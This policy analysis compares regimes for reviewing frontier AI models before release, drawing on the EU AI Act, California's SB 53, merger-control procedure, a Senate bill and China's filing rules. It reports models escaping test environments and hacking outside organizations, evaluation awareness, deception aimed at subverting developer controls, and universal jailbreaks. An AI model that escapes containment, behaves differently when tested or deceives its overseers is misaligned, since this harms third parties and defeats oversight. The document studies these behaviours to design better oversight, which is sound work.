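Some of these rules do delay release until the developer has finished its own work. A signatory of the EU Code must finish its risk assessment before releasing a model, and a Californian developer must write its report before opening its model to customers, but neither needs anyone's consent.

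The EU AI Act requires some companies to wait for an assessment before selling certain high-risk AI systems, a category that depends on what a system is for. When the Act requires an outside assessment and the company built the system on its own general-purpose model, the July 2026 amendments make the AI Office responsible for the assessment. The amendments also postponed the high-risk duties, which an ordinary chatbot release would not trigger.

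### Four moments to file

Before training starts, nobody can test the model, but the developer can tell an authority how much compute it plans to use, what abilities it expects the model to have, how it will protect the weights and which tests it intends to run. Every later harm can still be prevented at this stage, including theft of the weights and accidents during testing.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how such notices could develop. Companies would first tell the government about planned training runs. Later they might submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those required for nuclear plants. Eventually regulators might have to approve each run, as they already do for some risky biological experiments and for rocket launches. The Article 52 notification resembles the first step because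 it can arrive before training starts, but the Commission cannot use it to stop the run.

Belfield thought the burden would be modest because companies already plan such expensive training runs carefully, and regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies, each doing only one or two runs a year. That would mean five to twenty filings a year. Epoch AI's projection for the start of 2027 is roughly in line with that range, but its projection for 2030 implies several times as many filings unless the threshold rises.

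A company could also choose not to report a run. To address this, Belfield proposes that data centers report how their chips are used. In one method he cites, an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to return a solution in time may be busy with an unreported run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

A more basic weakness of mandatory approval before training is that a refusal would rest on a forecast. The case for a notice at this stage is much stronger than for a license, because a notice based on a wrong forecast does little damage.

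By the time staff start using a model internally, the weights exist and the company can test them. An authority could see real results and check what the model has access to inside the company. It could still prevent harm from an AI agent with too many permissions on company systems, or from a model that helps to build a more dangerous successor. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California's experts recommended independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. To address the danger of more dangerous successors, they also recommended a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. This can happen inside one company before any release, so a rule that applies only at release would not prevent it.

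A requirement to file before internal use is hard to apply because such use has no obvious first day. Engineers try out partly trained versions, then improved ones, then give a few colleagues access. The draft SAFE AI Act would require testing before internal deployment, so someone would have to decide when that deployment begins. A workable version might tie the filing to an event that a company can date, such as giving the model access to live systems or assigning it to research on the next model.

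If the developer files before a limited preview, the authority can also learn from the company's own use of the model, and the safeguards are closer to their final form. The preview customers are few and known, so the developer can cut them off if something goes wrong, and the public has not yet had a chance to misuse the model. Order 14409 places its voluntary government access at this stage. However, harm may already have happened within the company, and a model that can find thousands of software flaws is dangerous even if only one careless customer has it.

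Officials have the most evidence at general release, when they can examine the final safeguards and ask what happened in the preview. The "release gate" in Belfield's proposal would let regulators demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before authorizing a risky model. They could still prevent mass misuse at this stage, and if the weights are to be published, this is the last chance to do so. But by then the company has spent its money and may have announced a release date, so it is hard for officials to ask for anything that takes months.

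### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of July 2026 is a difficult case for rules that begin at release, because the OpenAI model behind it was still unreleased. Broadband Breakfast reports that the company's internal evaluation prompted models to attempt advanced exploitation. The hacking then took place somewhere the testers had not intended.

Neither California's transparency report nor the EU Model Report was due, because OpenAI had not yet offered the model to anyone. An Article 52 notification may have been due already if the model was above the threshold and OpenAI planned to sell it in the EU, but officials could not have determined from an estimate of its training compute whether the test environment was secure.

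SB 53's summary of internal risks comes closer, since it covers models in use inside the company. But companies file it only every few months, and a company could argue that testing a model doesn't count as using it.

National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes four kinds of event that a developer must report to California: unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls. A break-in at another company that injures nobody does not clearly fit any of these categories, unless the agent deceived OpenAI while escaping. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators had narrowed some of the categories to events that actually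 result in harm. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would not have required actual harm, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it left out deception.

The EU Code handles this case better. Signatories report incidents over a model's whole life, including development, and they must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that their model was involved. That deadline is short enough to help other possible victims, though it would not have protected Hugging Face.

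Moving the filing to the start of internal deployment would not necessarily have helped either. Companies run evaluations partly to find out what to put in such a filing, and in this case the evaluation itself caused the harm. A rule could have prevented the breach only if it applied before the dangerous test, required the company to show how it would keep the model contained, and let someone competent check. But a rule that made testing slow or legally risky would encourage companies to test less. A standing containment standard, checked once for each test facility, would interfere less than a separate filing for every experiment.

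Random Lengths News refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Because these incidents are so frequent, the period before release needs its own filing rules, which a single escape would hardly have justified.

### The quality of filings so far

Little is publicly known about the quality of the filings. The EU Code lets developers send Model Reports to the AI Office through a secure channel, and California's internal-use summaries are confidential. The European Commission's enforcement powers also began only on August 2, 2026, and it planned to spend the year before that helping developers comply. Outsiders can most easily judge California's published frameworks and transparency reports.

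*Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 Carnegie study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, treats SB 53 as a way to produce evidence, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies verify the companies' claims. More than ten months after the law took effect, the choices the study lists as still open to California include how detailed a framework has to be and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. It also urges the state to become better able to evaluate and to make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Until California settles how much detail it expects, nobody can say with confidence that a framework with little detail breaks the law.

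Mondaq noted that the Office of Emergency Services had also not yet released its official reporting system and was offering contact details in the meantime. The statute did not define "discover," the word that starts the 15-day clock for reporting incidents. A company could therefore start counting when an engineer first noticed something odd or when its lawyers finished looking into it.

Critics of the law have mostly examined its text. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rated the law strong on volume of disclosure but vague on accountability, because it requires no independent audit. The law also doesn't require red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, so a developer could file a long and accurate report about rather shallow testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53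 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies do what they publish, and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group was campaigning against copying the law nationally, but its description of the enforcement gap matches Stanford's.

California Governor Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Of the three state frontier AI laws, only Illinois's will require large developers to bring in an auditor.

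## From first screening to in-depth review

Once a filing arrives, officials have to decide how closely to look at it. Studying every model for months would hold up many harmless releases, but if officials only skim the filings, they miss dangerous models. The usual compromise is a short screening for every filing and an in-depth review, with information requests and testing, for the few that worry officials. No frontier AI law in force has this design in full, but competition authorities have applied it to company mergers for decades.

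### Two stages in merger control

Companies planning a large merger in the EU must notify the European Commission and may not complete the deal until the Commission clears it. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, the screening stage, Phase I, lasts 25 working days, or 35 if the companies offer to change the deal or a member state asks to take over the case. By the end of Phase I, the Commission must either clear the merger or, if it has "serious doubts" that the merger is compatible with the EU's internal market, open an in-depth review, Phase II.

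Phase II lasts 90 working days. The Commission gets 15 more if the companies offer changes late in the process, and up to 20 more with their agreement, for a total of up to 125 working days, or about six months. The count pauses if a company misses the deadline for answering a formal information request. Around the fortieth day, officials who still have concerns set them out in writing, and the companies can then see the evidence, reply and ask for a hearing.

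The Commission can prohibit a merger only if it finds that the merger would significantly impede effective competition, which is much harder to establish than serious doubts. Officials can therefore open an in-depth review because they are unsure whether a merger is harmful, but they must establish that it is before they block it.

The American system has no such formula. According to the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) *What Is the Premerger Notification Program?* (2024), companies notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then usually wait 30 days. If either agency decides during that period that it needs to know more, it sends a "second request" for information and documents. The companies must then wait until 30 days after they comply, so the length of the second stage depends partly on how fast they hand over their records. To stop the deal, an agency has to ask a federal court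 for an injunction. Under the U.S. Code (2011), the agencies can end the waiting period early in individual cases.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 25 working days, up to 35 | Usually 30 days |
| Opens the second stage | "Serious doubts" | An agency's decision that it needs to know more |
| Second stage | 90 working days, up to 125, plus stopped time | Until 30 days after the companies comply |
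| Filings in the latest full year | 384 (2025) | 2,006 (fiscal 2025) |
| Share reaching the second stage | About 3% since 1990; under 1% in 2024 | 2.1% (fiscal 2025) |

Few mergers reach the second stage. The European Commission opened Phase II in 304 of the 9,647 mergers notified between September 1990 and May 2025 (European Commission, 2025). The share was about 7 percent in 1999 and under 1 percent in 2024, when the Commission opened Phase II in three of 392 cases. Officials can work through so many filings partly because most are easy. The law firm Kirkland (2026) reports that companies notified about 85 percent of the 2025 mergers under a simplified procedure for deals unlikely to harm competition.

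In the United States, *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* by Ciani-Dausch, Belin and Hart (2026) reports that about 9.7 percent of deals received an initial investigation in fiscal 2025. The agencies sent 41 second requests, 32 of them for deals worth $500 million or more. According to the FTC, they took 18 enforcement actions against mergers that year.

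An in-depth (Phase II) review seldom ends in a ban. Over the period its statistics cover, the European Commission prohibited 33 mergers after Phase II, cleared 65 unchanged, and cleared 151 after the companies agreed to conditions. Companies withdrew another 56 during the review. In-depth review thus serves mostly to negotiate changes. Companies also agree to changes earlier to avoid it, and the Commission cleared 361 mergers with conditions in Phase I. Developers might likewise offer an AI authority stronger safeguards or a smaller preview to avoid months of testing.

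The whole process takes longer than the official time limits suggest. Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* puts the average Phase II investigation at 15.5 months in 2025, though only two ended that year, and 22.5 months in 2024. Pausing the clock adds time, as do the talks companies hold with officials before filing, which have no fixed timeline and can last many months in complex cases. The Commission prefers to hold these talks because it can't extend Phase I for complexity alone.

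Officials can also screen using only the information in the first filing. In February 2025, the two American agencies introduced a longer form so they could learn more during the initial wait about how the merging companies compete with each other. A federal judge in Texas struck it down a year later, and the agencies went back to a form that is nearly 50 years old. An Article 52 notification contains little beyond a compute estimate, so it would be a far worse basis for screening than either form.

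Merger officials can also use market shares as a quick indicator of harm and compare a new case with nearly 10,000 past European decisions. AI officials have no similar measure of the danger a model poses and no similar body of decisions.

### A Senate bill with an optional review

In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced a bill to create a review of this kind for frontier AI. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), S. 5616, which Congress did not enact, would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by an official with national security experience.

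The office would have designed a standard evaluation for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. A developer that wanted to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have run the evaluation itself and sent the office a written notice with the results. Under the bill, deployment included any access outside the developer's custody, even a limited preview, but not internal use.

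After receiving a notice, the office could choose whether to open a review. Officials would assess the developer's results with standardized rubrics, which the office would also send to Congress, and decide whether the safeguards were sufficient. They could demand any further materials they considered necessary, and might have used this power to test the model themselves. They would have 90 days from accepting the notice to finish the review and five more to announce the result.

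If officials found that the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, they could prohibit its deployment but would have to explain why. The developer could then submit new materials for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The office would have to complete the new review within 90 days and give it priority over other work, and the Secretary would also have 90 days for an appeal. A developer that lost the first review and won the second could therefore spend about six months in review, not counting the time it needed to fix the model. Knowingly deploying a prohibited model would carry a sentence of up to ten years in prison.

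The most useful idea in the bill is its baseline. The evaluation had to measure how far a model raised risk above what a person could do "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model." If 10 percent of testers can plan a certain cyberattack with textbooks, a search engine and small AI models, and 25 percent can when they also have the new model, the model adds 15 percentage points. Because the baseline excludes all covered models, a developer could not defend a dangerous model by pointing out that a rival's covered model was just as dangerous. But the baseline includes models below the compute threshold, so it would rise as small models improved, and a new frontier model with the same capabilities would look safer each year.

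The bill also left open how much expertise "a person" had. A model may help a novice a great deal but a trained virologist hardly at all, so the office would have had to choose which level of expertise to assume.

S. 5616 was weaker on timing. Section 8(d) required the notice but set no minimum time between notice and release, and the bill contained no express standstill. The Secretary of Commerce could set timelines by regulation, which might have closed the gap. Without such a regulation, a developer could give notice one day and release the model the next, and officials would be reviewing a model already in public use.

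The definition of a covered model contained a similar slip, requiring that the model be "accessible to users in the United States." Read literally, this excludes unreleased models. A court would probably read the phrase more broadly, since otherwise the office would have nothing to review before deployment.

The bill set a standard for prohibiting a model but none for opening a review, so the first stage depended entirely on officials' judgment. The American AI Security Act of November 2026 has a longer first screening instead of a separate second stage. The screening period is 30 days and can be extended.

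### Alerts and evaluations in the EU

The EU AI Act gives officials most of the tools for an in-depth review but does not tie their use to a model's release. The process can start with the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts recruited by the European Commission to advise on enforcement. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or should be classified as having systemic risk.

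An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled (Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*). It must also identify a contact at the developer and describe the facts and the reasons for concern (ai-act-law.eu). This procedure is fairly demanding for a step that only prompts officials to look at a model. Experts with only a vague concern about a new model would find it hard to assemble a reasoned case and 31 votes before its release.

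After an alert, the Commission can choose whether to use its powers. Article 91 allows it to request documents and information from the developer. Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model if the documents do not settle whether the developer has complied, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Article 93 covers the measures it can then ask the developer to take.

A regulation setting out the details took effect on August 10, 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* lists what the regulation covers, including how developers must give access to a model, how the Commission chooses outside experts, and how it opens and closes proceedings that may end in a fine. Few outside evaluators get as much access as the Commission could require under the draft regulation, which, according to the law firm CMS, included access through programming interfaces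 and to source code, model weights and the infrastructure on which a model runs.

In merger control, an official must decide on every filing by a fixed date. Under the AI Act, a developer can notify a model, file its report and release the model without anyone at the AI Office having decided whether it needs an in-depth review. However, the Commission can open an evaluation at any point in the model's life, whereas it can revoke a Phase I merger clearance only in narrow circumstances, such as when a company supplied incorrect information, and has done so once. Being able to evaluate a model at any time suits AI better because some abilities are discovered only in use, but it doesn't prevent harms in the first week after release.

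### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission's first big test of these powers concerns models that were not on sale. It involves the OpenAI breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 and Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organizations. The scientific panel met on October 9 at the request of digital technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office then asked both companies, on the panel's advice, about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

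The companies replied on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent information requests and was assessing the answers. In merger terms, the case was still in Phase I about five months after the Hugging Face breach.

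The companies could make a serious legal argument. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover a model that is still in testing. But a Commission official told Punto Informatico that, although the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, they begin to apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

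That reading makes practical sense, but it is hard to find in the Act's wording. Article 2 withholds the exemption from "testing in real world conditions," which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose. An attack on an operating company happens in the real world, but no one at OpenAI intended to test a model on Hugging Face's servers.

Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks of developing them as well as of selling them. Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But a company could reply that the duty concerns models it has placed on the market, and that the escaped model was a different one. The outcome may depend largely on how closely that model was related to products already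 on sale.

Even if the Commission wins this argument, its powers over an unreleased model would begin only when the model escapes. Officials would still have no basis for examining the test environment before then.

### China's filing system

China requires a security assessment and a filing before many chatbots and similar services open to the public. The requirement comes from its Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, and covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people. A company files with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which examines the documents before the national office does. In practice, companies wait for acceptance before they launch, although the Chinese term for the filing suggests it is only a record.

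The pass marks are set out in a public technical standard, TC260-003, from February 2024. It requires a company to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The company must test the model on at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of sampled questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of sampled ordinary questions. People must check at least 4,000 random items of training data by hand, and 96 percent of those must be acceptable. A national standard based on TC260-003 took effect in November 2025.

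Other regimes could usefully borrow the limit on refusing ordinary questions. Without it, a developer could pass by making the model refuse almost everything during the test and relaxing the refusals afterwards. The 90 percent mark is less suitable for other regimes because a model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable for insults or biased remarks, but even one correct answer is too many when the question is how to make a pathogen.

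China's regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and the total exceeded 600 in 2025. It publishes the names of services that pass but not of those it turns away, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate. Companies that build an app on a model that has already passed go through a lighter registration. China therefore sorts services by type before they file, while a merger authority reads the filing first and then sorts cases by how worrying they look.

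### What should open an in-depth review

Legislators designing a two-stage regime for AI have to decide what sends a model to the second stage. They could use one or more of the tests below.

| Test | In-depth review opens if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The model exceeds a set result on a standard test | Developers can train to stay just below it |
| Margin | The result comes within a set distance of a danger level | Someone has to define the danger level |
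| Novelty | The model has a new design, new tools or a large jump in ability | New features are common and often harmless |
| Doubt about safeguards | Officials are not convinced that the safeguards will hold | Depends on the quality of the evidence |
| Official discretion | Officials think it necessary | Hard to predict and open to political pressure |

A fixed cutoff score for in-depth review is quick to apply and treats every company alike. Requiring models to score below the danger level by some margin is usually better, because every test has some error. Suppose a model completes 45 of 100 hacking tasks and officials regard 60 percent as dangerous. If the tasks are independent, the standard error is the square root of 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 100, or about 5 percentage points, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be 55 percent. That leaves only five points to allow for the better prompts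 and tools that users will find after release. If the model completes the same share of 400 tasks, the standard error falls to 2.5 points, which leaves ten points. Requiring a margin therefore gives developers a reason to run larger tests, since a more precise result can keep a safe model out of in-depth review.

Novelty is easy to establish from the filing, before any testing, and it covers dangers that no existing test measures. But if novelty were the only criterion, a harmless model with an unusual design would go to in-depth review, while a familiar model with excellent hacking skills would not.

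A test based on doubt about safeguards comes closest to the "serious doubts" test in merger control. Its great advantage is that the developer has to supply convincing evidence. A company with a thin filing would go to the second stage even if officials had found nothing wrong. Under a score test, a company whose poor testing produced a low score would pass.

S. 5616 and the AI Act both leave officials to decide whether to open an in-depth review. This discretion lets them act on a tip from an employee or on a pattern across several filings. But an agency whose political superiors want a quick release could decline to open a review, and no one could prove that it had broken a rule. The best arrangement is probably to open a review automatically when a model comes within a published margin of the danger level, and to let officials open others if they give reasons. Developers could then predict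 most reviews, and officials couldn't quietly skip the review of a model that comes too close to the danger level.

### A worked example with 50 filings

Officials have to choose how cautious to make any screening test. In a hypothetical year, an authority receives 50 filings, five of them for dangerous models, though nobody knows which. A light screen catches 90 percent of the dangerous models and clears 80 percent of the safe ones, while a strict screen catches 98 percent but clears only half of the safe ones.

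| Expected number in a year | Light screen | Tight screen |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models sent to in-depth review | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Safe models sent to in-depth review | 9 | 22.5 |
| Total in-depth reviews | 13.5 | 27.4 |
| Dangerous models missed | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The light screen misses a dangerous model about once every two years, and the tight one about once every ten years. The tight screen requires 13.9 more reviews a year to catch 0.4 more dangerous models, or about 35 extra reviews for each additional model caught. If each review took 90 days, officials would have about seven open at any time instead of about three. Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on the harm they prevent. Catching a model that would help somebody start an epidemic clearly justifies 35 reviews, but catching one that would produce a wave of phishing emails hardly does.

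The comparison so far assumes that in-depth reviews are always right. Suppose instead that reviewers recognize only 90 percent of the dangerous models that reach them. With the light screen, the authority then stops 4.05 of the five. The tight screen doubles the caseload, and if this makes reviewers hurry and recognize only 80 percent, the authority stops 3.92. A more cautious screen can therefore make the public less safe unless the authority can handle the extra reviews.

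The merger figures are a poor guide to how many reviews to expect. If only 3 percent of the 50 filings went to the second stage, officials would conduct 1.5 in-depth reviews a year, and even with a perfect screen, at least 3.5 of the five dangerous models would be cleared without one. A low share works for mergers because most notified deals are harmless. A frontier AI regime covers a few models that legislators singled out because they might be dangerous, so a much larger share ought to reach the second stage.

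Officials would also find it hard to learn how well their screen worked. The light screen clears 36.5 models a year, including, on average, one dangerous model every two years. If officials reviewed five cleared models a year at random, they would find a dangerous one about once in 15 years. They would learn more from reports of incidents after release, but by then the harm would have begun.

### How well tests before release predict behavior in use

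The percentages in the example are invented, and nobody can yet replace them with measured ones. That would require comparing many models' test results with their later behavior in use. Researchers have better evidence on how particular tests go wrong.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its usual tests had looked good and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for flattery, and the company relied on the favorable results. A screen based only on scores would also have cleared the update, but an official with discretion could have acted on the testers'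 concerns.

Models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. The result does not establish that models behave better when they recognize a test, but the possibility makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence, and repeating the same kind of test in the second stage would not help. An in-depth review should include a different kind of evidence, such as records of how the model behaved on real work inside the company.

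Tests of skill appear to carry over to real use better than tests of conduct. According to KultureGeek, in Anthropic's three incidents an error by its testing partner, Irregular, had given Claude a real internet connection in what should have been a simulation. Claude got into the three organizations' systems by fairly simple means, including weak passwords. Three incidents are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the kind of hacking skills these tests measure can work on real targets. Officials should therefore take a high score on a dangerous skill more seriously than a reassuring score on behavior.

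The result of a safeguard test depends heavily on how long the testers keep trying. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that every system it tested had universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that defeat a model's safeguards across many topics. In one comparison of two models released six months apart, finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about ten minutes on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one. A screening that gave testers half a day would probably have caught the weakness in the earlier model but missed the one in the later model.

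## Deadlines, decisions and the power to stop a release

Officials learn more from testing a model for weeks than for half a day, but the developer cannot release the finished model while they test it. A law that makes developers wait therefore needs a review clock, which is a time limit with rules for starting, pausing and extending it. It also needs a default on expiry, a rule for whether the developer may release the model if officials have not decided in time.

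### What starts and stops the clock

A developer cannot tell how long it will wait from the number of days in a statute, because the review period may start when the developer files, when officials accept the filing as complete, or when testers get working access to the model. S. 5616 would have counted from acceptance. De Mooy argues that the delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 this summer exposed gaps in the voluntary reviews under Order 14409, where nobody had defined when the 30 days start, why officials may extend them, or what happens when they end.

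Suppose a developer files on June 1 under a 30-day limit. On June 8 officials notice that some test logs are missing, and the developer supplies them on June 18. On June 28 officials ask a question that the developer takes six days to answer. If the clock runs from filing and never stops, the review ends on July 1, three days before the answer arrives. If the clock starts once the file is complete and pauses while officials wait for the answer, the review ends on July 24, 53 days after filing.

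If officials alone decide when a filing is complete, they can extend any deadline by asking for one more document, but if the developer decides, it can start the review period with a nearly empty file. A workable compromise would treat a filing as complete unless officials list the missing items within about a week, and would let them list only items on a published form.

Pauses in the review period need limits too. Officials can fairly stop the clock while a developer is late with an answer or the testers have lost access to the model, since otherwise the developer could shorten the review by being slow. But if officials could also stop it because they were short of staff, the deadline would not constrain them. Some room for extension is still reasonable, because testers sometimes find something alarming in the last week. The 30-day extension in the American AI Security Act would allow for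 this.

### Who bears the cost of a slow authority

When officials miss a deadline, the legal default determines who bears the consequences. Allowing release exposes the public to a model that nobody has finished checking, while barring it means the developer loses sales and its customers go without a model that may well be harmless.

The size of the drawback depends on how overloaded the authority is. For example, an authority might have four testing teams that each need 30 days to review a model, while developers file six models at the start of every month. The teams review the oldest filings first.

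| Default after 30 days | Result in the first year | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Release allowed | 24 of 72 models go out without a finished review | The public |
| Release barred | 24 models are still waiting at the end of the year, and a new filing waits six months for its review to start | Developers and customers |
| One 30-day extension, then release allowed | No model goes out unreviewed for three months, then two a month do, or 18 in the year | Developers first, then the public as well |

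The extension works well for a temporary rush. If the developers had filed six models in one month and two in the next, the teams would have caught up and reviewed all eight. If the shortage is permanent, the extension only postpones unreviewed releases. From the fourth month, two models a month go out unreviewed, and every developer waits about 60 days instead of 30.

Defaults also affect how people behave. If release is allowed when the deadline passes without a decision, a developer may gain by answering slowly or by filing when it knows the testers are busy. A government could also weaken oversight by cutting the agency's budget, without changing the law. If release is barred, officials have little reason to hurry, because the public will blame them for a disaster but rarely for a late product. Developers, however, then have a strong reason to want the agency properly funded.

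A law could let developers release hosted models if officials miss the review deadline, but bar them from publishing model weights until officials decide. Officials can finish reviewing a hosted model after its release and, if they have the power, order the developer to withdraw it. Nobody can undo the publication of weights, so the stricter rule would apply only to irreversible releases.

### OpenAI's proposal of June 2026

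In June 2026, OpenAI published a plan for federal legislation that would require testing but leave the release decision with the developer. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces the plan with a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

Under OpenAI's plan, developers would have to submit the most capable models to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, before public release. CAISI would assess what the model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how much risk remains. It could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would then publish the findings and its response to them. Congress would set a deadline, and if CAISI missed it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints," the developer could release the model without penalty. The requirement would begin only after CAISI had enough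 expertise and capacity, but the plan does not specify who would judge that.

Khan argues that calling the plan "mandatory" overstates what it does. If the evaluator cannot withhold permission, the plan amounts to a well-funded government red team with a disclosure requirement. The developer has to explain itself to the public before release and may be liable for severe harm afterwards. Khan considers this workable for most risks but not for the worst ones, such as a biological attack, because a lawsuit cannot undo the harm.

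Her sharpest criticism is that the requirement is weakest when CAISI is busiest, because an overloaded evaluator misses more deadlines and each missed deadline allows a developer to release its model. She notes that a related House draft implied funding of about $100 million a year. Computing would be a fairly small part of the expense, because running a finished model costs much less than training one. The harder problems would be paying experts who could earn far more in industry and setting up classified computing facilities.

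Khan suggests either funding CAISI well enough to keep up or changing the default to a time-limited extension. The example of the four teams suggests that funding matters more. An extension would have helped in a month when several companies released models at once, but would not have made up for two missing teams.

Khan acknowledges one advantage of OpenAI's plan, which is that no single government office could censor a product by refusing to approve it. The missed deadline also does less damage than it would under a law with a veto. CAISI could not have stopped the release anyway, so the public loses only a published finding. That finding could still matter a great deal, because a company that released a model against a public warning from CAISI would have trouble explaining the decision to customers, insurers or a jury.

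### Clearance, conditions, limits, delay and prohibition

Officials who can only approve or prohibit a model will sometimes approve one they have doubts about, because a ban seems excessive. If their options are unlimited, they may instead leave the developer waiting without a formal decision. De Mooy proposes a closed list of outcomes to avoid both problems. Officials could clear a model, clear it with conditions, allow a limited release, delay it for a fixed time to gather more evidence, or restrict it under a named legal power. They would have to give written reasons for each decision, tied to published standards.

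Conditions on clearance suit a hosted model. The developer might have to check the identity of users who ask for help with laboratory work, or keep a tool switched off until a filter passes a test. Someone has to verify that the developer complies, so a conditional clearance takes more of the authority's resources than an unconditional one. Conditions are nearly useless for published weights, because the people who download them have made no promises to the authority.

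A limited release lets selected users benefit early while officials watch for trouble. It works best when the same capability helps both attackers and defenders, as when a model that finds software flaws goes first to the people who can fix them. But it also means officials decide which companies get a head start. If officials instead delay a release without setting an end date, the delay becomes a ban that nobody has had to justify.

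The original FRONTIER Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, has useful language for partial restrictions, although it covers emergencies rather than routine review. An order could apply to particular people, uses or channels of access. The Commerce Secretary could also tie an order to safeguards, for example by suspending a model for anonymous users until the developer installed a specified protection. The order would have to state the criteria for lifting it and describe any fix that would remove the danger.

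The American AI Security Act would in effect make each NSA recommendation a condition of release, while OpenAI's plan would not do this for CAISI's recommendations.

### Reasons, hearings and appeals

De Mooy would require officials to explain the evidence, reasoning and standard behind a restriction, because a developer cannot contest a decision it does not understand. Officials could withhold only what national security requires. The developer would also have a defined way to get the restriction lifted and could appeal to a different government authority. She points out that companies already have these rights in drug regulation, aviation and export control.

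The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too close to allow it. A final order would require a written finding with facts and reasons. The dates below assume that the developer requests a hearing on the last possible day and that the Secretary uses all the time allowed.

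| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | The developer asks for a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary rules on the developer's case |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. If the developer asked for a hearing and the Secretary had not ruled by day 45, the Secretary could not issue a final order and the provisional one would lapse. The Secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts. The developer could then go ahead, even though the Secretary had already judged the risk imminent. A department that lost a week to illness or a holiday shutdown might have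 to let a dangerous model back into use.

The developer could also object that the Secretary would choose the officer who conducts the hearing, and that no court could review a provisional order before a final one existed, except on constitutional grounds. If the order lapsed after 45 days, the developer might never get to argue in court that the order was mistaken. Being offline for 45 days could ruin a company with one main product.

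The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it, and the judge could set it aside only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or contrary to law. The court would have to set a schedule within ten days. The developer could also ask the Secretary to lift the order and would get an answer within 14 days.

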